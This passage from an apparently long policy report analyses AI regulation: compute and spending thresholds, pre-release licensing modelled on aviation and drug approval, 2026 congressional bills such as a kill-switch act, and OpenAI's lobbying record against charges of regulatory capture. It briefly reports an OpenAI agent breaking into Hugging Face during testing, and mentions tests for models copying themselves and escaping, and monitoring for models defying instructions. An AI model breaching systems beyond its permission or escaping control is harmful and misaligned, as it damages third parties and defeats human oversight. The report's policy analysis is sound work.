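|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | 147.1 |
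| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | No | No | 148.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | No, by 3% | No | 149.7 |

The four scores are close enough that their ranking is uncertain, yet the estimates of computing power differ by a factor of more than 80. A law with a threshold of 10^26 operations would cover Grok 4 but not GPT-5, although OpenAI might still fall under it because of another model. DeepSeek's model is so close to the EU's threshold that how regulators count could decide whether it is covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the operations used to generate artificial training data or to repeat part of a failed run. States might answer differently, which would leave the same model covered in one state and exempt in another.

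A compute threshold made more sense when the size of a training run was the main influence on a model's ability. Caputo (2025) explains that governments could then predict roughly what a run would produce and focus on the big companies best able to bear the burden of regulation. He thinks reasoning models such as o1 have weakened that case.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would largely give up on measuring models and regulate large developers as companies. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. Dean Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office.

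Compute has failed as a measure of what a model can do. OpenAI's small o1-mini outperformed many larger models in mathematics and coding, and would almost certainly have escaped SB 1047. Its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-sized o1 in those subjects within a few months. A law could try to name dangerous abilities directly, but researchers still disagree about how to measure them, and a lab would have a reason not to look for such an ability if finding it made the lab subject to the law.

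They also argue that some risks do not come from any single model. A lab might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its security. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold. They compare AI with banking, where products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. Drug regulators can approve one product at a time because a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

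A spending threshold would also exempt start-ups, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to reduce the pressure towards market concentration. Legislators would have to update it less often than a compute threshold, because the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their models do. A company might try to stay under the threshold by splitting its research among several subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and that an attempt would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier.

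A spending threshold would also cover companies that a revenue threshold misses. A lab that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing would escape SB 53's heaviest duties, even if its models were as large as OpenAI's. Under the billion-dollar spending test, it would have the same duties as OpenAI. This makes sense for safety, since a model's danger does not depend on whether its developer has customers. But it would be worse for competition, because a well-funded newcomer would have to pay for compliance before it had any sales.

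Any single line creates a jump in costs for the company that crosses it. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes to let duties grow gradually, as banks' capital requirements do. He would score the potential damage from a model used inside a lab as

score = training compute × autonomy × reach

where autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, and 1 stands for the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry at the time. A model trained with 10^26 operations that was half as autonomous as the leader and reached a tenth as far would score 5 × 10^24. Labs with higher scores would have to do more testing and accept more audits, while small and open-source projects would have light duties. A company would gain little by staying just below some number. The cost is that a regulator would have to estimate how autonomous each model is, and a young company could find it hard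 to work out in advance what it would owe. Mehta also keeps some sudden triggers, for instance when a test finds a dangerous ability.

### Which rivals a rule could still hold back

Supporters of these laws answer the charge of protectionism by arguing that a high threshold burdens only the leaders. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a high compute threshold would exempt smaller developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the same case for their spending threshold. They are right about direct costs. The largest labs pay them and an exempt start-up does not, so the law slightly narrows the leaders' advantage.

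Companies that have just crossed a regulatory threshold, like the hypothetical Firm B, have the best reason to complain. A fixed cost burdens them most, and they are also the most likely to take customers from the leaders, since they have already found the money to train large models.

Other companies may limit their models to avoid the duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect developers to have an incentive to keep models just under a compute line, which is easier than holding down revenue. A lab could train with slightly fewer operations and have the model use more compute on each answer. It is unclear how much the lab would lose by doing this. The DeepSeek and Moonshot models in the table reached about GPT-5's score with far less training compute, so staying under 10^26 operations may matter little to a company following the leaders, though it may seriously hinder one trying to overtake them.

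American rules probably do least to hold back foreign labs. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. Most of the leading Chinese models for which it estimates training compute fall below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Alibaba's annual revenue is far above California's $500 million threshold, but Epoch's speculative estimate for its Qwen3-Max is 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's 10^25 line but well below California's. A duty on developers also has little effect on an open-weight model that customers have already downloaded. An American law that slowed only American labs would shorten their lead over Chinese ones, so a lab that wanted protection from Chinese competitors would have to ask for something else, such as limits on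 which models American companies may use.

The exemption for smaller companies may not last. If open-weight models trail by four to six months, then within about half a year a company below the threshold can offer roughly the abilities that the leaders' models had when the law first covered them. If those abilities were dangerous enough to justify the law, legislators will find it hard to justify exempting a smaller company that offers them. They could lower the threshold, which would cover the competitors they had meant to spare, or keep it and let the same abilities spread without any duties attached. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that frontier companies would still need their own rules, and that governments should spend heavily on making critical infrastructure harder to attack. They admit that they have no very good answer on how to regulate everyone behind the frontier.

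## Licences and approval before release

Under a licensing law, a lab can have a finished model and waiting customers and still be unable to sell it. No other kind of rule can restrict a company so tightly. Licensing can also strongly protect companies already in the market, because a smaller competitor has to pay for the same application and survive the same wait. The size of both effects depends on what requires a licence and what happens while an application is pending.

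### Licence, approval or veto

"Licensing" sometimes means that a company needs permission to be in the business. Once licensed, it can release as many models as it likes while it meets the conditions. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed something close to this in 2023. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for an American approval system, their proposal would have required a developer to have programmes for risk management, testing before release and incident reporting to hold a licence.

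In other versions, the company must apply for every new model. *Certified Safe* takes this approach, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses for new types of aircraft and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for new drugs. A government can also let companies release models without prior approval, while keeping the power to block or shut down any that look dangerous.

| Power | What the company does before a release | If officials do nothing |
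|---|---|---|
| Licence for the developer | Keeps to the conditions of its licence | The release goes ahead |
| Approval of each model | Applies, and shows that the model is safe | The release waits |
| Power to block or halt | Nothing, or gives notice | The release goes ahead |

Model-by-model approval requires the company to show that its model is safe, whereas an agency that can only block models has to discover that a model is dangerous. This difference matters because the regulator usually knows much less about a model than its developer does. *Certified Safe* argues that a regulator with the power to force a product off the market is effectively an approval regulator, since it controls what companies release, but this would be true if the regulator knew as much about the model as the developer did.

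American drug law was once somewhere between the two. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poison used in antifreeze killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety, but a drug could go on sale if the FDA didn't reject it within 60 days. Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States.

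### From the first filing to the release

*Certified Safe* adapts the FAA's procedure for approving aircraft and describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration that would run it. A company would first report how much computing power it planned to use. Only models trained with more than 10^26 operations would need approval.

For each large project, the agency would appoint a board of independent machine-learning experts and its own senior inspectors. Before training could start, the company would send the board a full description of the model and its training data, a schedule, its safety measures and the security of its data centres. It would also have to predict how well the model would perform at several points during training. The company would have good reason to predict accurately, because it would pay for unnecessary security if it guessed too high, and the board could order a pause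 if it guessed too low.

During training, the agency would compare the model's test results with the predictions. It would also list the requirements the model must meet before release, while the company planned a test for each one. In aviation, too, planning overlaps with building prototypes, which saves time. After training, the company would run its tests. The agency would have full access to the model and would repeat a sample of the company's tests, perhaps adding private ones.

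The board would need overwhelming confidence that the model met every requirement. Aviation regulators can demand this because their requirements are exact. For example, an aircraft's emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Regulators add requirements for unusual designs, including 32 for the Airbus A380. Nobody has a comparable list for AI. *Certified Safe* calls for requirements that are specific enough to test and together cover every serious danger, but it acknowledges that a list of narrow tests can miss something important and still look reassuring. It cites Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* on the same difficulty. Where no single test could settle a question, the company would submit a structured argument that combined several kinds of evidence. A company with experienced lawyers and safety researchers would probably do this better than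 a newcomer.

A company that failed a requirement could offer more evidence, change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask permission for a narrower release. *Certified Safe* predicts that some companies would prefer the narrower release. An approval would list the permitted uses, and any other use would be illegal. A statute would probably add a right of appeal to the courts, although a lawsuit could easily outlast a model's commercial life.

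After release, the company would have to report incidents and retest the model periodically. Inspectors could fine the company, or suspend or revoke the approval. The FAA used a similar power in 2024, when it grounded Boeing 737-9 MAX aircraft until airlines had inspected them. An AI regulator would have a harder job, because a lab could secretly use an unapproved model internally or release a different model from the one the agency had tested.

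The FDA's experts have 6 to 10 months to decide on a new drug, after clinical trials that can take years. An AI agency could move faster by checking results as they came in. But the leading model typically keeps first place for only about seven weeks, which is shorter than even a two-month review.

### What approval would cost firms A and B

Suppose an application costs $30 million and the review delays each firm's new models by two months. If those models would bring in 30% of a firm's revenue, the delay costs it 5% of a year's revenue.

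| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $40 billion | $600 million |
| Application | $30 million (0.075%) | $30 million (5%) |
| Delay | $2 billion (5%) | $30 million (5%) |
| Total | $2.03 billion (5.1%) | $60 million (10%) |

The $30 million figure is invented, but it is within the range that medical device makers report. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young companies, in which the average cost of FDA requirements was $24 million for a moderate-risk device and $75 million for a high-risk one.

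Approval would cost A about five times as large a share of its revenue as the earlier invented rule, which combined a $10 million fixed cost with a 1% proportional cost. It would also put B at a greater disadvantage, with a burden 4.9 percentage points heavier than A's, compared with 1.6 points under the earlier rule. Of the four main kinds of rule, approval before release probably binds a frontier lab most and also protects it most from competitors.

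Nearly all of A's cost comes from the delay, while half of B's comes from the application. A would therefore care mostly about how quickly the agency worked, while B would care equally about speed and the price of applying. B could afford $60 million out of assets of $2 billion, but a company that depends on investors may struggle to raise more money while it has nothing new to sell. A's actual loss could be smaller than 5%, because if the agency delays every lab's new model, A's customers have nothing better to switch to and may keep paying for the old one.

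### What happened when the FDA asked for less

Nobody has run an approval system for AI models, so the best evidence on how approval affects market entry comes from other products. American law sorts medical devices into three classes. Makers of Class I devices mostly just register with the FDA. Makers of Class II devices usually have to show that the device matches one already on sale, and Class III devices generally need full approval backed by clinical evidence. The FDA sometimes moves a type of device into a lower class, and Rogers compared these types with similar ones that the FDA did not move.

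The closest parallel to abolishing a licence is moving a medical device from Class III to Class II. Rogers studied 12 such moves that the FDA made on its own initiative, including one for daily-wear soft contact lenses. Patent filings and new products rose by 140% to 315%. The number of companies entering the FDA's system for the first time rose by 600%, from about one every ten years for the typical device type to about seven. Established companies also moved into these markets, but the prices of medical procedures using the devices did not change measurably.

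New device submissions rose most among companies with little experience of the FDA. Rogers measured experience by how long a company had already spent waiting for FDA decisions. After the change, the least experienced quarter submitted about 850% more new devices, and the most experienced quarter about 50% more. This suggests that full approval had protected companies that already knew how to get through it.

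When the FDA moved devices from Class II to Class I, it removed the lighter review that Class II requires. New entry, measured by patents, rose by 72%, and the prices of related procedures fell by 32%. Rogers got the 32% figure by using a language model to match devices to procedures. With matches made by human experts, the drop was only about 14%.

Hospitalisations linked to the devices fell by 61% to 71% compared with the control groups after the lighter review ended, and deaths may have fallen too. Rogers attributes this to liability. Companies that had passed the Class II review could often use that as a defence in court. When the review ended, they lost this defence and had more reason to prevent injuries they expected to pay for.

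Two findings support this explanation. Large companies, which can afford to pay damages, improved their safety more than small ones. Safety did not change after a later round of deregulation in 2015, which covered devices that had already lost their legal protection. Liability therefore seems to have partly replaced review, although it worked less well on companies too poor to pay. Rogers suggests requiring small companies to buy insurance, which would give insurers a reason to supervise them.

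The moves from Class III to Class II are less reassuring. The slight rise in serious injuries could be chance, but Rogers's preferred estimate does not rule out a meaningful increase in hospitalisations. These companies mostly kept their legal defence, so they had no new reason to be careful.

### Why AI may not follow the same pattern

The device types the FDA chose to move to a lower class looked relatively safe and had been on sale for a long time. Rogers estimates that moving a device from Class III to Class II stops making safety worse once the type has been on the market for about 30 years. For a move from Class II to Class I, the figure is about 63 years. Testing before sale is most useful early in a product's life, when nobody yet knows all the ways it can fail. Frontier models are much younger than 30 years, so the study gives some support to reviewing them before release, even though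 its findings on entry count against licensing.

Rogers could also count injuries, because hospitals and manufacturers report them in large numbers. A catastrophe caused by AI would be rare, and an agency that had prevented one might have no evidence that it had. Liability would also be a weaker substitute, because a company with $10 billion in assets can pay for the harm from a faulty hip implant, but perhaps not from an engineered epidemic.

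Abolishing a licence would probably not increase the number of frontier labs by 600%. A doctor with a good idea can start a small device company, but a frontier lab needs hundreds of millions of dollars for computing power. The $30 million application would add 30% to the cost of a $100 million training run but only 3% to that of a $1 billion run. The application alone would therefore be a smaller barrier to entry in AI than it is in medical devices.

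Waiting for approval could weaken a lab's reason to invest, because a delay of two months may erase its whole lead over competitors. Medical device companies face a similar problem, since the wait uses up part of the life of their patents. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* reports on an economic model in which giving the riskiest devices three more years of protection raised development for the European market by about 13%. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it shows how losing protected time can discourage investment.

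### Who gets through faster

The calculation for A and B assumed that the agency treats both firms alike. Small changes to the procedure would greatly alter the result.

| Invented rule | Firm A's burden | Firm B's burden |
|---|---|---|
| The same review for both | 5.1% | 10% |
| A waits half as long because it is experienced | 2.6% | 10% |
| B waits half as long because A went first | 5.1% | 7.5% |
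| The government pays for B's application | 5.1% | 5% |
| A's model is exempt because it was already on sale | 0% | 10% |

An agency with few staff could easily justify faster review for experienced firms, because it would want to spend its time on companies it doesn't know. The board in *Certified Safe* would also consider an applicant's experience when deciding how closely to supervise a project. But faster review would halve the rule's binding effect on A and leave B's burden at almost four times A's. A's lead would also grow by however much longer B had to wait.

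Being first can also put a lab at a disadvantage. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* cites a study of medical technology in which Stern distinguishes between not knowing how the regulator will understand a new technology and not knowing what it wants to see in an application. The first company to apply with a new kind of model would face both problems. By the time a follower applied, the agency would have designed its tests and perhaps published guidance on how to pass them. If A applied first and waited 13 weeks longer than B for approval, its seven-week lead would become a six-week deficit.

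Licensing would favour experienced labs if the agency mostly reviewed larger versions of familiar models. If new models kept bringing new abilities, review would slow the leading lab, which could then have a selfish reason to oppose licensing.

Anderljung and colleagues recommended subsidies to limit smaller organisations' compliance costs. Paying B's application fee would cost the government $30 million and remove almost all of B's disadvantage. A would still lose 5% of its revenue to the delay, so lawmakers could keep nearly all of the licence's constraint on A while removing most of the protection it gives A from competitors. The subsidy would not help a company that runs out of money while waiting for approval.

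Exempting products already on sale, known as grandfathering, does the reverse. Rogers notes that many Class III devices that predated the 1976 law on medical devices never had to go through full approval. If A released its model a month before an AI law took effect and B released one a month after, A would pay nothing and B would pay 10% of its revenue. If both models were already on sale, both firms would gain an advantage over any company that had not yet released one.

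AI models go out of date so quickly that this advantage would soon fade, unless the exemption also covered updates. *Certified Safe* would let a company adjust an approved model to fix security problems while customers kept using it, provided it told the agency and repeated some tests. A lab could try to pass off an improvement as a security fix, so the regulator would have to decide when an updated model counted as a new one.

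### How near these powers came to law

In late 2026, members of Congress mostly discussed powers to stop a model that its developer was otherwise free to release. The main federal proposals did not include the approval system that OpenAI's chief executive asked for in 2023.

In September 2026, Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of advanced models it judged unsafe and impose a duty of care on developers. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), drawing on Reuters reporting, said the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would hold and disagreed about who should run the safety tests. They had published no text by 14 September. A month later, The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington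 block?* reported that the three senators had drafted a bill, but gave no new terms.

Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. The bill's text had been published and the bill assigned to a committee. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to do so after an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that a company that defied an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

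That penalty is about 12 times B's average daily revenue, but only 18% of A's. If that were the only consequence, A could ignore the order and still make money. The FRONTIER Act would also allow criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Executives who risked prosecution would probably find those harder to ignore.

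The Kill Switch Act would apply to a system that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and that earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year, so a new model might not be covered until it had been on sale for a year. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. That breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to it. A rule requiring approval before training would at least have covered the model.

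Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October that would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

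In June, the government's use of export controls, which restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, had led Anthropic to suspend its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The company's draft would give the government a new power to stop dangerous models and would limit who could use that power. Whether those limits would have prevented the June suspension depends on whether a court would treat an export restriction as a suspension.

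A blocking power like this would cost a lab much less than approval in an ordinary year. If A faces a 1% chance each year of a three-month block on a model that earns $4 billion a year, its expected annual loss is $10 million. That is 0.025% of A's total revenue and about a two-hundredth of what approval would cost it. The power would also give A little protection from competitors, because B would pay no application fee and face no routine delay. Fear of a block could still lead a lab to hold a model back, but the power would do little about a danger that neither the lab nor the government had noticed.

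Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September, when they announced a bill to ban "superintelligence" permanently, though they had not introduced it by the middle of that month. Their definition included systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Companies could not apply for permission, so neither experience nor money would help them. The ban would bind the leading labs first and let their followers catch up until they reached the same limit, so it would do little to protect the leaders from competitors.

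Lieu wanted Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the new members took office in January 2027. He doubted that it would pass a comprehensive AI package by then, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. In late November his bill was still in committee. Any bill that hasn't passed by January has to start again in the new Congress, where Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. Thune and Cruz will be in the minority, and Lieu will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House.

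## OpenAI's calls for regulation since 2023 and the accusation of capture

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for something very close to approval before release. That is the rule that would bind a frontier lab most and also protect it most from competitors. Critics soon accused OpenAI, the leading lab, of seeking regulatory capture. The company has since asked for several different things, some of which are hard to reconcile with Altman's testimony.

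### What Altman asked the Senate for

According to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make if they were in charge. Altman wanted a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted each model to pass specific tests before release, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and he wanted audits by independent experts.

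Altman's written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), was looser, suggesting "licensing or registration requirements" for powerful models and incentives to comply. A registration law might only require a company to tell the government that a model exists.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold for licensing should fall. Altman said computing power would be the easiest measure but he would prefer to define dangerous capabilities. Pressed for examples, he offered a model that could help create new biological agents, or one that could manipulate a person's behaviour or beliefs. The second example fits poorly with what he had just told another senator, that the capabilities of models at the time did not call for a licensing agency. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also testified, cited research, not yet peer reviewed, in which chatbots with opinions changed their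 users' views. On that evidence, a persuasion threshold might have covered models already on sale, perhaps including quite small ones.

Marcus often criticises OpenAI, but he too wanted a safety review before release, modelled on the FDA's. The established companies did not all ask for the same thing. According to the rush transcript published by Hendrix (2023) in *Transcript*, IBM's Christina Montgomery told Senator Lindsey Graham that she did not think the country needed an agency to regulate the technology, though she later agreed that she could imagine one. IBM was not a leader in building the most capable models, so it may have expected to bear some of the cost of a licensing system and get little of the benefit.

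### What OpenAI would have exempted

Altman told the senators that the pressure "should be on us", on Google and on the few other companies in the lead. He warned against burdens that a company like OpenAI could handle but a smaller one couldn't.

Six days later he and two colleagues set out the exemption in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wanted an international authority, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, with power to audit the most advanced projects and restrict their release. Companies and open-source projects working below "a significant capability threshold" would be exempt from such rules, including "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". They thought the risks of existing systems were similar to those of other internet technologies.

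That reasoning also exempted OpenAI's own products. The proposal would have cost the company almost nothing in May 2023 and might have cost it little later. Altman testified that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it, so a law requiring long testing would have raised OpenAI's costs less than those of a rival that tested for a few weeks.

The post suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast capability at the frontier could grow each year. Such a limit would have hurt OpenAI, because it restrains whoever is in front and lets the others catch up. A separate limit for each company would have kept the leader in front, but OpenAI did not propose that.

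### The accusation and the replies

Marcus supported a licence, but he warned at the hearing that capture could produce a system in which nothing really happens and "we just keep out the little players". Senator Josh Hawley said that federal agencies usually end up under the control of the interests they are supposed to watch, and asked why Congress shouldn't just let people sue. Altman replied that he thought people could sue already, and that clearer laws would be good.

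Critics outside the Senate were blunter. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, compared a licence to train a model to a licence to write code. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture through lobbying. The computer scientist Andrew Ng said some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source.

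The investor Marc Andreessen made the free-market version of the accusation, using an old idea from economics about bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists supported a ban on alcohol for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported it because they profited from selling alcohol illegally. Andreessen's bootleggers included chief executives who would make more money if the government protected a small cartel of AI companies from start-ups and open source.

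These critics also had interests. Meta gave its models away, Hugging Face depended on people doing so, and Andreessen's firm invested in start-ups. They could still be right about the effects of a licence, but they mostly inferred OpenAI's motives from those effects.

OpenAI's reply was the exemption, which answers the complaint about start-ups fairly well but the complaint about open-source developers badly. Altman wanted an agency that could withdraw a licence, and Marcus wanted one that could recall a product. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so if the agency insisted on that power, developers could not legally release models above the threshold in open form. OpenAI could comply at some expense because it keeps its models on its own servers, but Meta would have to stop releasing models above the threshold openly.

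### Lobbying in Brussels

In June 2023 *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act, citing documents obtained from the European Commission. In a paper sent to officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, though people could use it in high-risk ways. Drafts under discussion would have treated general-purpose systems as high-risk by default and so required documentation and human oversight. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain that wording. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same thing. OpenAI said it had commented at policymakers' request.

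This story is hard to reconcile with the charge that OpenAI wanted heavy regulation to keep rivals out, though it is often told as proof of hypocrisy. A company trying to keep rivals out would have welcomed expensive duties on every general-purpose model. In both episodes, OpenAI accepted strict rules for future systems and resisted them for the ones it was selling. That is consistent with self-interest, but also with an honest belief that GPT-3 was fairly harmless and its distant successors would not be.

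### What OpenAI asked for next

In August 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required the developers of very expensive models to test them and write safety plans. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that the federal government should make such rules. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, replied that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once there was an actual bill.

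In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. In 2023 he had already named losing ground to China as one of the risks of creating a new agency. By 2025 he evidently thought this risk outweighed the case for a licence.

In August 2025, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked California's governor to treat a lab as compliant with the state's rules once it had signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice, or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the EU code, and it was already working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so it would have met California's requirements from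 the start. Signing alone would have been enough, whereas a state law can punish a company that breaks its promises. Lehane argued, correctly, that a state lacks the secret information and expertise to test for threats to national security, but California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure.

The letter gave OpenAI little protection from smaller rivals, since it asked the state to exempt them. It would only have lowered OpenAI's cost of complying with the state law.

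OpenAI's requests became more demanding in 2026. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), announced in June, called for a national framework built on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, with CAISI as the main federal institution. In July, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) called this method "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard. Lehane wanted federal testing, independent audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. He also warned of "policy creep" in state laws and said states should not carry out highly technical reviews. He wrote that CAISI could shift the emphasis from accountability after harm to prevention. In practice, accountability after harm largely means liability, and in the same year OpenAI backed Illinois's SB 3444, which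 would shield compliant labs from some lawsuits.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. On 9 September 2026, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress for mandatory national requirements before it adjourned. He also endorsed four more California bills, including one on independent organisations that assess AI risks. He admitted that OpenAI had not supported some of these bills before, and wrote that it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. In July he had worried about states adding to their laws, but he now wrote that harmonising those laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place".

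| Date | What OpenAI asked for | Permission needed before release? |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | A licensing agency, tests and audits | Yes |
| August 2024 | Federal rules instead of SB 1047 | Not stated |
| May 2025 | No approval before release | No |
| August 2025 | Credit under state law for signing other frameworks | No |
| July 2026 | Federal testing, audits and incident reports | Not stated |
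| September 2026 | Mandatory national rules, and shared standards for when to slow or stop | Not stated |

The September post comes closest to the 2023 testimony. It supports standards for when development should stop but names no authority that could order a company to stop.

### The charge returns

Labs that ask for regulation are still accused of seeking regulatory capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering. Lehane plainly expected the same charge in September 2026, when he wrote that federal rules should cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, and should not entrench incumbents or become a way of regulating open models. He also argued that public rules would reduce the concentration of power, because the leading labs now largely write their own. That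 is a fair point about power over safety decisions, but it has little to do with market share.

Lehane wants rules that are based on capability and apply to only a handful of companies. But he expects open models to approach today's frontier and become widely available, and once they do, a law may be unable to meet both conditions.

OpenAI may also have a head start on some of what it recommends. Lehane wanted to require developers to monitor their models for behaviour that breaks human instructions, and OpenAI had already introduced such monitoring for GPT-6 Astra, its newest model. A rival without it would have to start from nothing, as DuPont's competitors did with substitutes for CFCs. But he also described a rule OpenAI had advocated in California, which would require developers to notify any organisation whose security a model breaks through during development or testing. That rule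 would probably apply to OpenAI, whose agents had attacked Hugging Face.

### What it would take to prove capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard for alleging capture in their 2014 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. The accuser should say what policy the public interest called for, and show that the actual policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, that the industry intended this, and that its actions plausibly caused much of the shift. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, in which the rule still helps but does less good than it should. A licence that protected OpenAI and also prevented a catastrophe would be weak capture at most.

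The licence would probably have entrenched OpenAI to some extent if Congress had passed it and models had reached the threshold. In the invented example from the last section, approval cost the smaller firm about twice as large a share of its revenue as it cost the larger firm. Developers of open models might have faced a ban. Google could have paid for a licence as easily as OpenAI, so the licence would probably have protected the leading labs as a group, and OpenAI would still have had to compete with the others in that group.

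The record doesn't settle whether OpenAI sought regulation to protect itself from competitors. Altman told Senator Cory Booker that having only a few companies at the leading edge brought benefits as well as dangers, since regulators would have fewer to watch. A critic could cite this as evidence that it did. On the other hand, Altman testified that he owned no equity in OpenAI, and its investors' profits were capped at the time, although the company has since removed the cap.

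Leads at the frontier became far shorter after GPT-4 lost first place. If OpenAI had wanted a licence as a barrier, it should have wanted one more as its lead shrank, but it turned against the idea. This timing counts against the theory that the 2023 request was a plan to keep rivals out. It also makes it harder to believe that OpenAI was determined to bind itself, because a delay does more damage to a lab with a short lead. In July 2025, two months after Altman called approval disastrous, OpenAI released an AI agent that it treated, as a precaution, as able to help a novice cause serious biological harm. This was close to one of the thresholds he had offered Ossoff, though he had spoken of new biological agents and the precaution did not depend on the threat being new.

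The proposed licence never became law, so it can't be a case of regulatory capture. The EU's AI Act is the best candidate, since OpenAI asked for a change and the wording it objected to disappeared. But three companies wanted that change, and there is a decent public-interest argument for it, because a default high-risk label would have burdened harmless uses. The final Act also gave general-purpose models separate duties.

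The veto of SB 1047 is weaker evidence of OpenAI's influence than it looks, because Meta, Google and several members of Congress also opposed the bill. Governor Newsom said he objected because it singled out the largest models regardless of their use. He also rejected an argument close to OpenAI's main one, that California had no role in such matters. SB 53 as signed lets the state accept equivalent federal rules for incident reporting, which is a small part of what Lehane requested in the 2025 letter.

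The 2024 paper *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, used interviews with 17 experts to look for subtler influence. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems officials think about, 13 described advocacy such as lobbying, and nine mentioned companies' control over information. The experts mostly feared that capture would produce weak regulation or none. That is nearly the reverse of the accusation Altman faced in 2023, and it fits OpenAI's conduct in 2024 and 2025 better. Interviews can show how influence might work but can't measure how much it changed any law.

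The 2023 hearing contains a small example of the process they describe. Altman offered to send Kennedy's office a long list of dangerous capabilities that the government should test for. When Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to administer the rules, Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

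## Required testing and independent audits

By 2026 OpenAI was asking for federal testing and independent audits instead of the licence Altman had wanted in 2023. Tests examine a model, such as how well it finds security holes in software, while audits examine the company, such as whether it ran the tests it had promised.

### Who sets the pass mark

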